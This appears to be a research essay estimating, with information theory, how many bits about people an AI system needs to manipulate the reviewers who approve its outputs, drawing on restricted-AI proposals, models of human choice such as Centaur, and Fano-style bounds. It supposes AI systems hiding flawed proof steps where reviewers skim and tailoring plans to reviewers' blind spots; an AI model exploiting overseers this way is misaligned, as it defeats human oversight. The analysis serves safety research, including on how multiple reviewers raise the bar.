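# How much an AI system must know about people to manipulate its overseers

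## What does it mean to count the bits needed to manipulate an overseer?

Much research on AI safety assumes that an advanced AI system will learn a great deal about people, and tries to make it use that knowledge well. A smaller body of work tries instead to keep the system ignorant of people, so that it lacks the means to deceive those who check its work. Developers would train such a system on mathematics, physics or engineering and leave out, as far as they could, everything that describes how humans think, make choices and make mistakes. Whether this would protect anyone depends on how much a system must know before it can deceive. Getting one bad plan past one reviewer might take very little information, even though a full description of humanity would take an enormous amount. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, measures such amounts in bits.

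A system that designs mass-transit networks might receive data about a city and return a plan, with maps, ridership estimates and arguments for it. A reviewer reads the package and approves or rejects the plan, but cannot amend it or question the system. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a transit case in an essay that calls for more research on systems without models of people. They wanted to know how far a reviewer's approval is evidence that a plan is good. A system that writes mathematical proofs raises the same difficulty. A proof can convince a reader because every step follows, or because its one invalid step is where readers tend to skim.

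### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the reviewer approves half of all plans, her verdict on the next one gives one bit. Choosing among eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because three yes/no answers can single out any one of them. In general, choosing among n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits.

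Entropy extends the count to possibilities that are not equally likely. Claude Shannon built the theory of communication on it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). An outcome x with probability P(x) carries log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)). The verdict of a reviewer who approves nine plans in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is less than one bit because a guess of "yes" will usually be right.

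Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits that knowing X gives about Y. It equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains once one knows X. Suppose half of the plans come with a coloured map, and the reviewer approves 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Her verdict has an entropy of one bit for someone who has not seen the plan, and about 0.47 bits for someone who knows whether it has a map, so knowing whether there is a map gives about 0.53 bits about the verdict. Mutual information is symmetric, as *Measuring complexity* (2019) points out, so the verdict also gives about 0.53 bits about whether there is a map.

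These counts ignore meaning, which Shannon set aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. One bit about whether the reviewer takes sugar in her tea counts the same as one bit about whether she checks cost estimates, but only the second would help an AI get a bad plan approved, because it is relevant to her decision.

Mutual information also needs a range of possibilities to average over. There is such a range when developers pick a reviewer from a pool of a thousand, but not for humanity as a whole. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a plan to keep an AI system ignorant about people. A comment on the essay raises this problem, noting that nobody can run the training process many times in worlds where humans are different. So the statement that a system has "no mutual information with humans" is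 less precise than it sounds, at least until somebody specifies what else humans could have been like.

### Overseers, human models and manipulation

An overseer is a person or group who judges a system's outputs and can approve, reject or correct them. The transit reviewer is an overseer with unusually narrow powers. A human model is any part of a system that predicts what people think, approve or do, whether engineers built it in or the system learned it. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that predicts with high accuracy whether people would approve of a described outcome. A human model can also be as small as the single line "plans with maps get approved", which is a fairly good model of the transit reviewer.

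Manipulation here means getting a decision from an overseer by exploiting an error, bias, incentive or blind spot instead of giving good reasons. An incentive could be a bonus that the reviewer earns for each plan she passes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for experiments at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In their account, rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses the target's capacity to reason. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how options appear, as separate categories.

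Not every bad approval involves manipulation. Suppose a reviewer misses a false step at line 40 of a proof. If the step is there only because the system is weak at algebra, the reviewer has made a mistake, but nobody has exploited her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, handle such cases by requiring intent. In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, which implies nothing about its inner life. This condition is meant to separate chance influence from systematic influence, though they add that there is no consensus yet on how to measure intent.

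A rough test for telling a manipulative error from an honest one is to imagine a different reviewer, with different blind spots, whom the system could have learned about. The honest error would stay at line 40, while a manipulative one would move to wherever the new reviewer doesn't look. Only the manipulative error's position has mutual information with the reviewer's blind spots.

An awkward intermediate case arises if developers train the proof system on thousands of verdicts and reward it for each approval. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors come to match the reviewers' blind spots, perhaps without any planning by the system. Carroll and colleagues would say that the system had an incentive, since the behaviour raised its reward in training, but would leave open whether it had intent. The distinction makes little difference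 to a count of bits, because either way the system's outputs now depend on information about the reviewers that it gained in training.

### Why anyone wants an ignorant system

A restricted system is an AI that its developers train and use only in a technical domain, while withholding as much information about humans as possible. Two proposals shaped the idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, set out the older version on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a "genie" (an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user) that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads. Yudkowsky hoped that limiting how the AI models minds would avert several dangers. The genie would have trouble deceiving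 or manipulating its programmers, and it would not simulate people in enough detail for the simulations to suffer. It would not reason about distant hostile superintelligences, and it would find self-improvement somewhat harder because it would lack much insight into minds like its own. It could still understand matter and technology well enough to do something of great consequence.

This approach would be hard to carry out, as the Arbital entry acknowledges. Developers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the genie was trying to model a human, including when it modelled something that humans had partly shaped. For a genie that plans transit, this would include modelling the streets, the timetable and the passengers. In one version of the design, human monitors approve each new subject before the genie models it, which the entry says becomes demanding if the genie proposes a new human-modelling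 domain every second.

Under Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI" proposal, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger hoped this would bring the economic benefits of powerful technical AI, such as progress on protein folding, from a system far less able to trick people. He also thought that a model that never represents agents such as humans might be less likely to become an agent with goals of its own. He acknowledged that the best possible STEM AI would probably still have goals at odds with ours, so safety depends on training never producing that model. He also noted that a system that cannot reason about people cannot help with research on aligning other AI systems to them.

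STEM AI is meant to have no model of humans, while the genie may have a crude one, a difference that matters for counting bits. Yudkowsky even allowed the genie a somewhat better model of what the programmers intend, provided it was not good enough for the genie to manipulate them psychologically. This assumes a threshold somewhere between understanding a programmer's request and being able to exploit the programmer, but he did not say how high it is.

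Christiano doubted the whole approach in his comment on the Arbital entry. He thought it improbable that people would accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also could not picture a system that its makers had more or less under control and that became dangerous only when it began to think about people. He thought such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would cause harm one way or another.

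General-purpose language models learn from huge collections of human writing, which makes them about as unrestricted as a system can be, but researchers are still considering partial restriction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists training on a limited dataset among the ways to keep an AI agent narrow enough to operate safely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses "machine unlearning", which suppresses what a trained model can do in a dangerous field such as biohazards but also rules out some legitimate uses. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers the removal of harmful material before training. It reports emerging evidence that this may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. None of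 that evidence concerns overseers, but if the pattern carries over, removing material before training would work better against fooling a reviewer if that is a complex skill than if it is a simple one.

### From ignorance to a quantity

One theorem supports withholding information. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that processing data cannot increase the mutual information between the data and something else. If a training set carried exactly zero bits about the reviewer, no amount of intelligence applied to it could produce any.

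Keeping a system from getting any information about people is a lot to ask. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever designed them, and Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable because people's work reveals how they reason. He wrote that moderate leakage might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable, and he disliked any scheme whose safety requires hiding a fixed set of facts from an ever more sophisticated system. Even if nobody could reconstruct humanity from a library of physics problems, that may not matter if manipulation needs only a small part of what there is to know about people. Deciding whether it matters requires distinguishing three quantities that are all called "information".

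**Description bits** are the length of the shortest statement of a fact or model, given stated background knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity formalises this. K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. Suppose the reviewer approves any plan that has one particular feature, and there are 1,024 features she might care about. If a system already has the list, identifying the right feature takes 10 bits. If it doesn't, the description must also convey what the feature is, which may take far more. The choice of programming language also matters, since it shifts every K(x) by up to some constant. That constant is negligible compared with the description of a whole civilisation, but it can easily be larger than 10 bits. A count of ten bits is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated background,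 and a system that has seen only physics has an unusual one.

**Acquisition cost** is the amount of data or number of trials needed to discover the fact. The reviewer's favourite feature is a 10-bit fact however the system finds it. A system that tries one feature per plan will need about 512 submissions on average. If it can include half of the remaining candidates in each plan, and she approves whenever the right one is among them, it needs only 10. If she reads two plans a week, the first method takes about five years and the second takes five weeks.

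The pseudorandom generators used in cryptography are an extreme case. They turn a short secret seed into a long string of digits, which therefore has a short description, but no efficient procedure can tell the string from true randomness without the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this to argue that the classical measures leave out something important because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their other example should worry anyone who relies on withholding data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned superhuman play from the rules alone, with no record of human games. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, and the program developed its skill through computation. When an answer follows from known rules, a system can compute it instead of learning it from data. But a system needs evidence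 to learn what a particular reviewer tends to overlook, because that does not follow from the rules of transit design.

Even a very clever system needs time to gather evidence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that search for useful hypotheses by testing them one after another. Greater intelligence improves an agent's choice of what to test but doesn't shorten the test. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit and in 902 when each took a hundred, although the two search problems also differed somewhat in difficulty. The agents explored an artificial landscape, not people, and the model assumes that the length of a test is fixed, which is a fair assumption for a reviewer who reads at her own pace.

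**The bits a system can send to its overseer** depend on the form of its output. If the transit system may only recommend plan A or plan B, each answer carries at most one bit. Grünwald and Vitányi note that this limit holds for any source with two possible messages, however long or intricate the messages are, so a one-bit answer can decide between two plans of a thousand pages each. If the system instead writes a report of 100,000 characters, the file can hold up to 800,000 bits at eight bits per character. This capacity doesn't measure what the system knows about the reviewer. A system that can write a long report but doesn't know what she overlooks can find it only by chance. If it has a detailed psychological model of her but must choose between A and B, it can only pick the plan that serves its ends.

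## How much smaller is a usable model of human choice than a full description of humanity?

Nobody has measured how many bits a full description of humanity would take, but researchers have estimated parts of what one person knows. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an adult has learned about English by asking how many possibilities a learner has to rule out for each part of the language. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, in a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of those bits, assuming a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and about one bit per word for each of 300 dimensions along which meanings differ. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, a rough sense of how common each word is adds 80,000, and grammar adds only about 700.

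The count leaves out intonation, what people imply, which words tend to follow which, and how particular people talk. It also covers only language, so it leaves out what a speaker wants or forgets to check.

Estimates for memory as a whole differ by a factor of ten thousand. Mollica and Piantadosi cite work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who inferred from people's performance on memory tasks that a person holds about a billion (10⁹) bits, excluding whatever the tasks didn't test. They also cite an older figure of 10¹³ bits, based on the number of connections between nerve cells in the cortex, which is an upper limit on what a brain could store rather than an estimate of what it does store. Multiplying any of these numbers by eight billion people would overstate the total, because two English speakers know mostly the same words, and describing the second takes relatively few extra bits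 once the first is described. Still, a full description of even one person would take many millions of bits.

### Why a rough model is cheap

A system trying to get a bad transit plan past a reviewer could do without nearly all of this. It needs to predict her verdict, and it can tolerate some mistakes. Rate-distortion theory, another of Shannon's inventions, gives the price of a description that is allowed to be wrong. One first chooses a measure of error, called the distortion. R(D) is then the least mutual information that a description X̂ can have with the truth X while its average error stays at or below D:

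R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all descriptions X̂ with average error ≤ D

A yes/no trait that splits reviewers evenly, such as whether a reviewer checks cost estimates, has an entropy of one bit. If a system's guess about a reviewer is wrong with probability D, its only remaining uncertainty is whether the guess is right. That uncertainty is at most h(D) bits, the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability D. The guess must therefore carry at least 1 − h(D) bits about the trait, and it carries exactly that much if it errs equally often in both directions. So the minimum, R(D), is 1 − h(D) for D up to one half.

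Predicting a choice with a 10% error rate requires about 0.53 bits of information, as much as the coloured map provided about the transit reviewer's verdict. A 25% error rate requires only about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what certainty requires.

The figure of 0.19 bits per reviewer is an average over a large group, since a single reviewer's trait can't be recorded in a fraction of a bit. A perfect record of the trait for 1,000 reviewers takes 1,000 bits. Recording 500 of them and flipping a coin for the others takes 500 bits and gives 25% error. Putting the reviewers in groups of three and recording only the majority answer in each group gives the same error with about 333 bits. In a quarter of the groups, all three reviewers match the recorded answer, and in the rest exactly one doesn't. More complex codes can approach the theoretical minimum of 189 bits.

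Predicting a trait takes even less information when most people share it. If 90% of reviewers skim the appendices, a system that assumes everyone does will be wrong 10% of the time. It only has to know that most reviewers skim, and needs no information about any particular reviewer.

These description lengths, in bits, depend on what counts as an error. If the measure counts only a reviewer's verdicts on transit plans, a model that gets those right has no distortion, even if it is wrong about her childhood, politics and taste in music. The theory also assumes that whoever writes the description already knows the truth and is deciding what to leave out, so it sets no limit on how hard the truth is to learn.

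### A formula for choices between gambles

Psychologists have been writing short descriptions of human choice for decades. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and don't weight outcomes in strict proportion to their probability.

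A preprint, *Centaur* (2024), includes a version with eight free parameters, which its authors used as a benchmark for a far larger model. In simplified notation it works like this:

- An outcome with probability p gets the weight a + b·p.
- A gain of x gets the value c·xᵈ, and a loss of x gets the value −e·(f·x)ᵍ.
- The value V of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight.
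- A person picks a gamble with probability proportional to exp(s·V), where s sets how reliably people pick the gamble with the higher value.

Three of the eight parameters are redundant, so five numbers are enough to produce every prediction the formula can make. Both e and f only scale the losses, and s can absorb the overall size of the weights and of the values.

Converting this into description bits requires assumptions about the precision of the parameters and the length of the formula. Data from n choices typically fix a parameter to within about one part in √n, so 10,000 choices justify a precision of about one part in a hundred, or 6.6 bits. Eight parameters then take 53 bits and five take 33. Writing down the formula adds 500 bits if it takes 100 symbols from an alphabet of 32, for a total of roughly 550. The assumption about the formula matters much more than the one about precision,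 and a different notation would give a different total. But even if the true figure were ten times larger, it would be less than a thousandth of the estimate for one speaker's English.

The formula isn't very accurate, though. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone in their training data, then scored its predictions for people outside that data. The score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.69. On choices13k, a large collection of choices between gambles, prospect theory scored 0.66 in the preprint, which is about 0.05 bits per choice better than a coin flip. By the formula for R(D), that is as informative as a guess that is right about 64% of the time when the options are equally popular. Using a single set of parameters for everyone severely limits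 the model's accuracy, since some people love risk and others avoid it.

### Very small networks

Prospect theory doesn't account for how earlier choices affect later ones. A reviewer who passed a bad plan last month may read the next one more sceptically, so a model of her would have to keep track of events like this. A variant of rate-distortion theory can measure how much of the past a model needs to retain. *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* applies it to language, where it measures how much people need to remember to predict future words accurately.

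*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) studied a related quantity in people and animals learning from rewards. A recurrent neural network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and its outcome. Each unit holds one number, so a two-unit network has to summarize all of the subject's past choices and outcomes in two numbers.

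There were six tasks. In the simplest, a monkey or a mouse chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often until the odds swapped without warning. In others, the first choice usually led to a particular second stage, where the reward was. The human tasks had more options or a second choice, and between 918 and 1,961 people did each one.

Networks with one to four units predicted animals' choices better than any of the more than 30 classical models the researchers tried, and as well as larger networks did. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's choices best, though those with two to four units still beat every classical model that tracked the same number of quantities. Ji-An and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but, in some cases, numerically modest.

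Networks with only one or two units still have 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the classical models. At 6.6 bits per parameter, these networks take about 260 to 530 bits to describe, close to the estimate for prospect theory. A network of the same type with 20 units has 1,200 weights just for the links among its units, or about 8,000 bits.

Very little of that can be specific to one person. In the task with four options, each participant made 150 choices, and each choice reveals at most two bits, so the record holds at most 300 bits about them. The rest of the network must come from other people's data. Ji-An and colleagues used that data by training a large "teacher" network on all the participants, then training each small network to imitate the teacher's predictions for one of them. For a typical mouse in one task, a small network needed 3,000 trials to outperform the best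 classical model without a teacher, and only 350 with one. A model of a reviewer would likewise have a part about people in general, which a system has to learn only once, and a much smaller part about her.

Some of the patterns the networks learned were simpler than the networks. In one monkey's data, the value of an option that had just gone unrewarded drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in classical models it faded towards zero. When the researchers added this rule to a classical model, the model nearly matched the two-unit network.

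### What size and data buy

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the opposite approach and built one very large model for all the experiments they studied. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. Then they trained Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict each choice from the transcript up to that point. They trained this model, which they named Centaur, on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

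Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that had one. Its average lead was 0.13, or about 0.19 bits per choice. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. The table shows the average and the results for three individual tasks. The figures for gambles come from the preprint, and those for guessing assume that every option is equally likely.

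| Task | Guessing | Small specialised model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, new participants | – | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Gambles (choices13k) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Two-stage task with a new cover story | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Task with three options instead of two | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The model that reaches this accuracy is very large. Its base model takes up 280 billion bits, at four bits per parameter, and the additional parameters trained on the experiments take up about 1.7 billion more. Centaur learned far less about people from the experiments than its file size suggests. Llama's score of 0.58 means that each choice holds, on average, about 0.84 bits of information that Llama could not already predict. The 9.6 million choices used in training therefore hold about 8 million such bits, and training cannot have extracted more than that.

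Size alone did not help much on average, since Llama without the extra training did slightly worse than the small models. The improvement came from the behavioural data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates the effects of size and data more directly. It finds that model size does not limit prediction on the kinds of experiment the model was trained on, but that larger models do better on experiments outside the training set. Binz and colleagues saw the same pattern with Minitaur, a version of Centaur built on an 8-billion-parameter model, which did well near its training data and less reliably elsewhere.

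Small models transfer badly to new tasks. For the three-option game in the last row of the table, the researchers took the specialised model's parameters from the most similar training experiment, which had two options, and the model did little better than guessing. They had no specialised model to compare on a test of logical reasoning, because none of the training experiments resembled it. Whether this would hinder a deceptive system depends on how varied its overseers' work is. A reviewer who judges one transit plan after another does roughly the same task each time, so poor transfer might matter less.

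Centaur's lead seems enormous on gambles. By the same conversion as before, its score is as informative as a guess that is right about 85% of the time, against 64% for prospect theory. However, Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices, which the formula lacked. In a rerun reported in the preprint, Centaur had to predict each choice separately, and its advantage disappeared. It only matched prospect theory on gambles and a two-parameter formula on choices between a reward now and a reward later. The preprint reports this test for only two experiments, because it is hard to do when later choices depend on earlier ones. In both, Centaur's lead came from information about the individual and owed little to a richer theory of people in general.

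A short formula can sometimes match the large model. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. This is closer to an overseer's job than anything else in the collection. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis from the transcripts, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. On a measure that penalises both bad predictions and extra parameters, where lower is better, a formula for this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting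 the ratings and trusting the best expert, and the new formula scored 71.7.

The new formula has two parameters for each participant, one for how much weight the best expert gets and one for how noisy the choices are. At 6.6 bits each, they take 13 bits per person. Finding the formula took far more information, since the researchers used a model of 280 billion bits and had to decide which of its predictions to study.

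### What a short formula takes for granted

A few hundred bits are not enough to model how people choose, because prospect theory takes probabilities and payoffs as inputs, and someone must first turn the situation into those numbers. An experimenter does this in a laboratory, but nobody has done it for a transit plan. A reviewer might see a station that opens two years late as a loss if she expected it on time, or as a gain if she expected no station at all. Prospect theory doesn't determine which, because it takes the reference point as given.

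The 550 bits are a conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), the length of the formula x given background knowledge y. Training on physics and mathematics gives a system part of y, including the concepts of probability and exponents, but it may not give the system the concept of a person who prefers one thing to another, or of a reader who gets tired.

The estimate for English gives a rough idea of how much information the missing part might require. Mollica and Piantadosi put a word's meaning at about 300 bits. If the system lacked 30 concepts, such as "loss", "expert" and "approve", it would need another 9,000 bits, which is many times the length of the formula but less than a thousandth of what an English speaker knows. This is probably too low, because 300 bits is only enough to pick out a word's meaning from all the others in the language, and a system that lacked most of those other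 meanings would need more.

Centaur has the same dependence in a more extreme form. Binz and colleagues transcribed every experiment by hand, following the original instructions where they could and simplifying where they thought it appropriate. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about someone else in an experiment continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself, and that this works only for patterns of behaviour that are preserved when the experiment is put into words. On this view, much of the knowledge about people is in the stories and in the huge amount of human writing that Llama learned from, and a restricted system would have neither.

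Other critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and could fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do. These are serious objections to Centaur as psychology, but they matter much less for manipulation, because a system that can predict which plans a reviewer will approve doesn't need to know why she approves them.

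The mechanism would start to matter if circumstances changed. Several researchers suspect that models like Centaur rely on shortcuts, such as regularities in the sequence of choices, and make little use of the task itself. Such a model could fail as soon as a reviewer got a new checklist. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tested this by removing the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback or the earlier choices from the transcripts of 32 experiments. The models drew on different kinds of information in different tasks, which shortcuts alone would not easily explain.

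A usable model of human choice is small only when the system already has the relevant concepts, the task stays much the same, and someone has already collected the data needed to learn the model, which for Centaur was millions of recorded choices. Under those conditions, the formula takes hundreds or thousands of bits, and the part about a particular person may take a dozen.

Being able to predict a choice also doesn't guarantee being able to change it, although experimenters have steered people in simple tasks with learned models of this kind. All of these scores are averages over questions that experimenters picked, many of them close calls. A system that submits plans to a reviewer picks its own questions, so it can choose ones whose answers are easier to predict. Prospect theory may be only as good as a guess that is right 64% of the time over thousands of gambles, but when one gamble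 pays more whatever happens, most people's choices can be predicted without any theory.

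## How much control over a decision can a few bits give?

An AI system trying to get a bad transit plan approved must choose a strategy, meaning the plan, maps and supporting arguments it submits. Some strategies work on some reviewers and fail on others, so the system does better if its strategy suits the reviewer on duty. Its target success rate determines the minimum amount of information about the reviewer that its choice must reflect.

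### The least a system must know

Suppose the city draws a reviewer at random from a large pool, and the system submits one package, which she approves or rejects. The blind success rate, p, is the chance that the best single strategy works on a reviewer about whom the system knows nothing in particular. Let q be the success rate the system wants, X the facts about the reviewer that affect her verdict, and A the strategy the system picks. Then, for any q that is at least p,

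I(X;A) ≥ d(q||p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

We can see why by considering a long record of submissions, where each entry pairs a reviewer with the strategy the system used on her. The success rate in this record is q. If we shuffle the strategies at random among the entries, a strategy no longer carries any information about the reviewer it is paired with. The success rate then can't exceed p, because no strategy does better than p against a random reviewer.

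Mutual information, I(X;A), measures how much the two records differ. It is the average, over all pairs in the original record, of log₂ of the ratio of a pair's probability there to its probability in the shuffled record. Suppose the clerk erases everything except whether each submission succeeded. Erasing data can't make the two records easier to tell apart, for the same reason that processing a training set can't add information about people. The success rate is q in the original record and at most p in the shuffled one. If the shuffled rate is exactly p, the same kind of average, computed from success and failure alone, is d(q||p). If the shuffled rate is lower, the records differ even more. So I(X;A) is at least d(q||p).

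The bound is a version of Fano's inequality, which statisticians use to show that accurate estimation is impossible with too little data. *An information diffusion Fano inequality* (2015) proves a similar result for any definition of success and any mix of cases, with p replaced by the best chance of succeeding blind. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) re-derives another such bound the same way, by reducing every outcome to success or failure and then comparing the two rates. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains that these bounds don't depend on the algorithm. A more intelligent system can make better use of what it knows about the reviewer, but it still needs the minimum amount of information.

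If the best single strategy works on 30% of reviewers and the system wants to succeed 90% of the time, it needs at least about 1.15 bits of information about the reviewer it faces, slightly more than the answer to one yes/no question can provide. If the best strategy works on only one reviewer in a million, reaching 90% takes at least 17.5 bits. That is still far less than the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for one adult's knowledge of English. If one strategy already works on 90% of reviewers, the system needs no information about the individual reviewer because it can use that strategy on everyone.

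| Blind success rate p | Bits to succeed 50% of the time | Bits to succeed 90% of the time | Bits to succeed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 9.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |

The second row has the same 0.53 bits that the coloured map gave about the transit reviewer's verdict, because even odds become 90% in both cases.

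### Why the minimum may not be enough

In some cases the minimum is exactly enough. Suppose reviewers come in ten equally common types, and the system has ten strategies. Each strategy works on three types, and three strategies work on each type, so p is 30%. A system that knows the reviewer's type, which takes 3.3 bits, can succeed every time. A less informed system might pick a working strategy 90% of the time and a failing one 10% of the time, choosing at random within each group. Its choices share 1.15 bits with the reviewer's type, which is exactly the minimum for a 90% success rate.

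Other pools are much harder to exploit. Suppose half of all reviewers share one weakness, and each of the others has one of 1,024 other equally likely weaknesses. The best blind strategy works half the time, so the table gives a minimum of 1 bit for certain success. But the system needs 1 bit to know whether a reviewer has the common weakness and, for the half who don't, 10 more bits to identify their particular weakness, for an average of 6 bits. The minimum depends only on two success rates, so it doesn't reflect how weaknesses are spread among the reviewers who resist the best blind strategy.

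If a fifth of reviewers catch every bad plan, the system can't succeed more than 80% of the time, however much it knows about them. The formula still gives a finite number of bits for a 90% success rate. It also assumes that the system makes one choice before getting any feedback. A system that can resubmit after a rejection also gains information from each verdict.

The bound applies to a rate over many reviewers, so a single success is only weak evidence that a system knows anything about its reviewer. When p is 30%, a system that knows nothing about its reviewer will still get past her 30% of the time. If auditors found that a system got past 90% of a large random pool, they could conclude that its choices carried at least 1.15 bits about those reviewers, even if the developers believed they had withheld all such information.

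### What the blind success rate depends on

A blind system knows nothing about the particular reviewer, but it still needs to find the single strategy that works best on reviewers in general. Suppose 1,000 features of a plan might matter to reviewers, but only one does, and it wins over 30% of them. A blind system that has learned which feature works succeeds 30% of the time, while one that has learned nothing about people has to pick a feature at random and succeeds 0.03% of the time.

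The difference between them is the about 10 bits needed to identify one feature out of 1,000, and the system has to learn those bits only once for the whole pool.

For a system trained on ordinary human writing, p is therefore close to the success rate of the best trick that works on people in general. A restricted system starts with a much lower success rate if its training data really left out what reviewers have in common. Withholding personal details about one reviewer is less effective because it doesn't change p.

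Measuring optimisation, meaning how strongly a system pushes the world towards its goals, also depends on background knowledge. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses Yudkowsky's proposed measure, log₂(1/P), where P is the chance of doing at least as well by default. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits, because the default chance of doing that well is one in four. The last column of the table has the same form, with p as the default chance. One reader objected that working out the default is nearly the whole problem. For example, getting a taco takes much less optimisation in Berkeley, where it is easy, than in a desert.

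The objection also applies to overseers. The blind success rate may be 30% for reviewers at the end of a long week and one in a million for the same people with a good checklist and plenty of time. The number of bits needed to manipulate an overseer depends on the pool of people, the strategies available and what the system already knows.

Developers can lower the blind success rate p even when they can't control what a system knows. At a target of 90%, each halving of p adds only about 0.9 bits to the minimum, so more careful reviewing raises the requirement slowly. Requiring several approvals can raise it faster. If five reviewers must all approve the same package, and each independently has a 30% chance of falling for it, the joint blind success rate is about 0.24%, and the minimum rises from 1.15 bits to about 7.3. If all five share the same weakness, the joint rate is still 30% and the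 minimum stays at 1.15 bits.

### What information adds to control

Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems, has a more general result about the value of information. Open-loop control acts without measuring the system, while closed-loop control, or feedback, measures it and responds. A hand brake is open-loop because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing, whereas a thermostat uses feedback.

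Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much the reading can help. They measured control by the entropy it removes, which is how much more predictable the system becomes. If X is the state of the system at the start and C is the controller's action, then

ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH is the system's entropy before the action minus its entropy afterwards. Each bit of information the controller has about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than blind control could.

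In the simplest case, a light switch is equally likely to start on or off, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't make its final position any more predictable, because a random switch is still random after a flip. A controller that sees the switch can make sure it ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, which lets the controller remove about 0.53 bits of entropy.

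The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), shows where the limit comes from. On the occasions when a feedback controller chooses a particular action, it acts exactly like a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it faces a narrower range of starting states. It can't remove more entropy from that narrower range than the best blind controller could. Its whole advantage comes from narrowing the range beforehand, which reduces the entropy of the starting state by I(X;C) bits on average.

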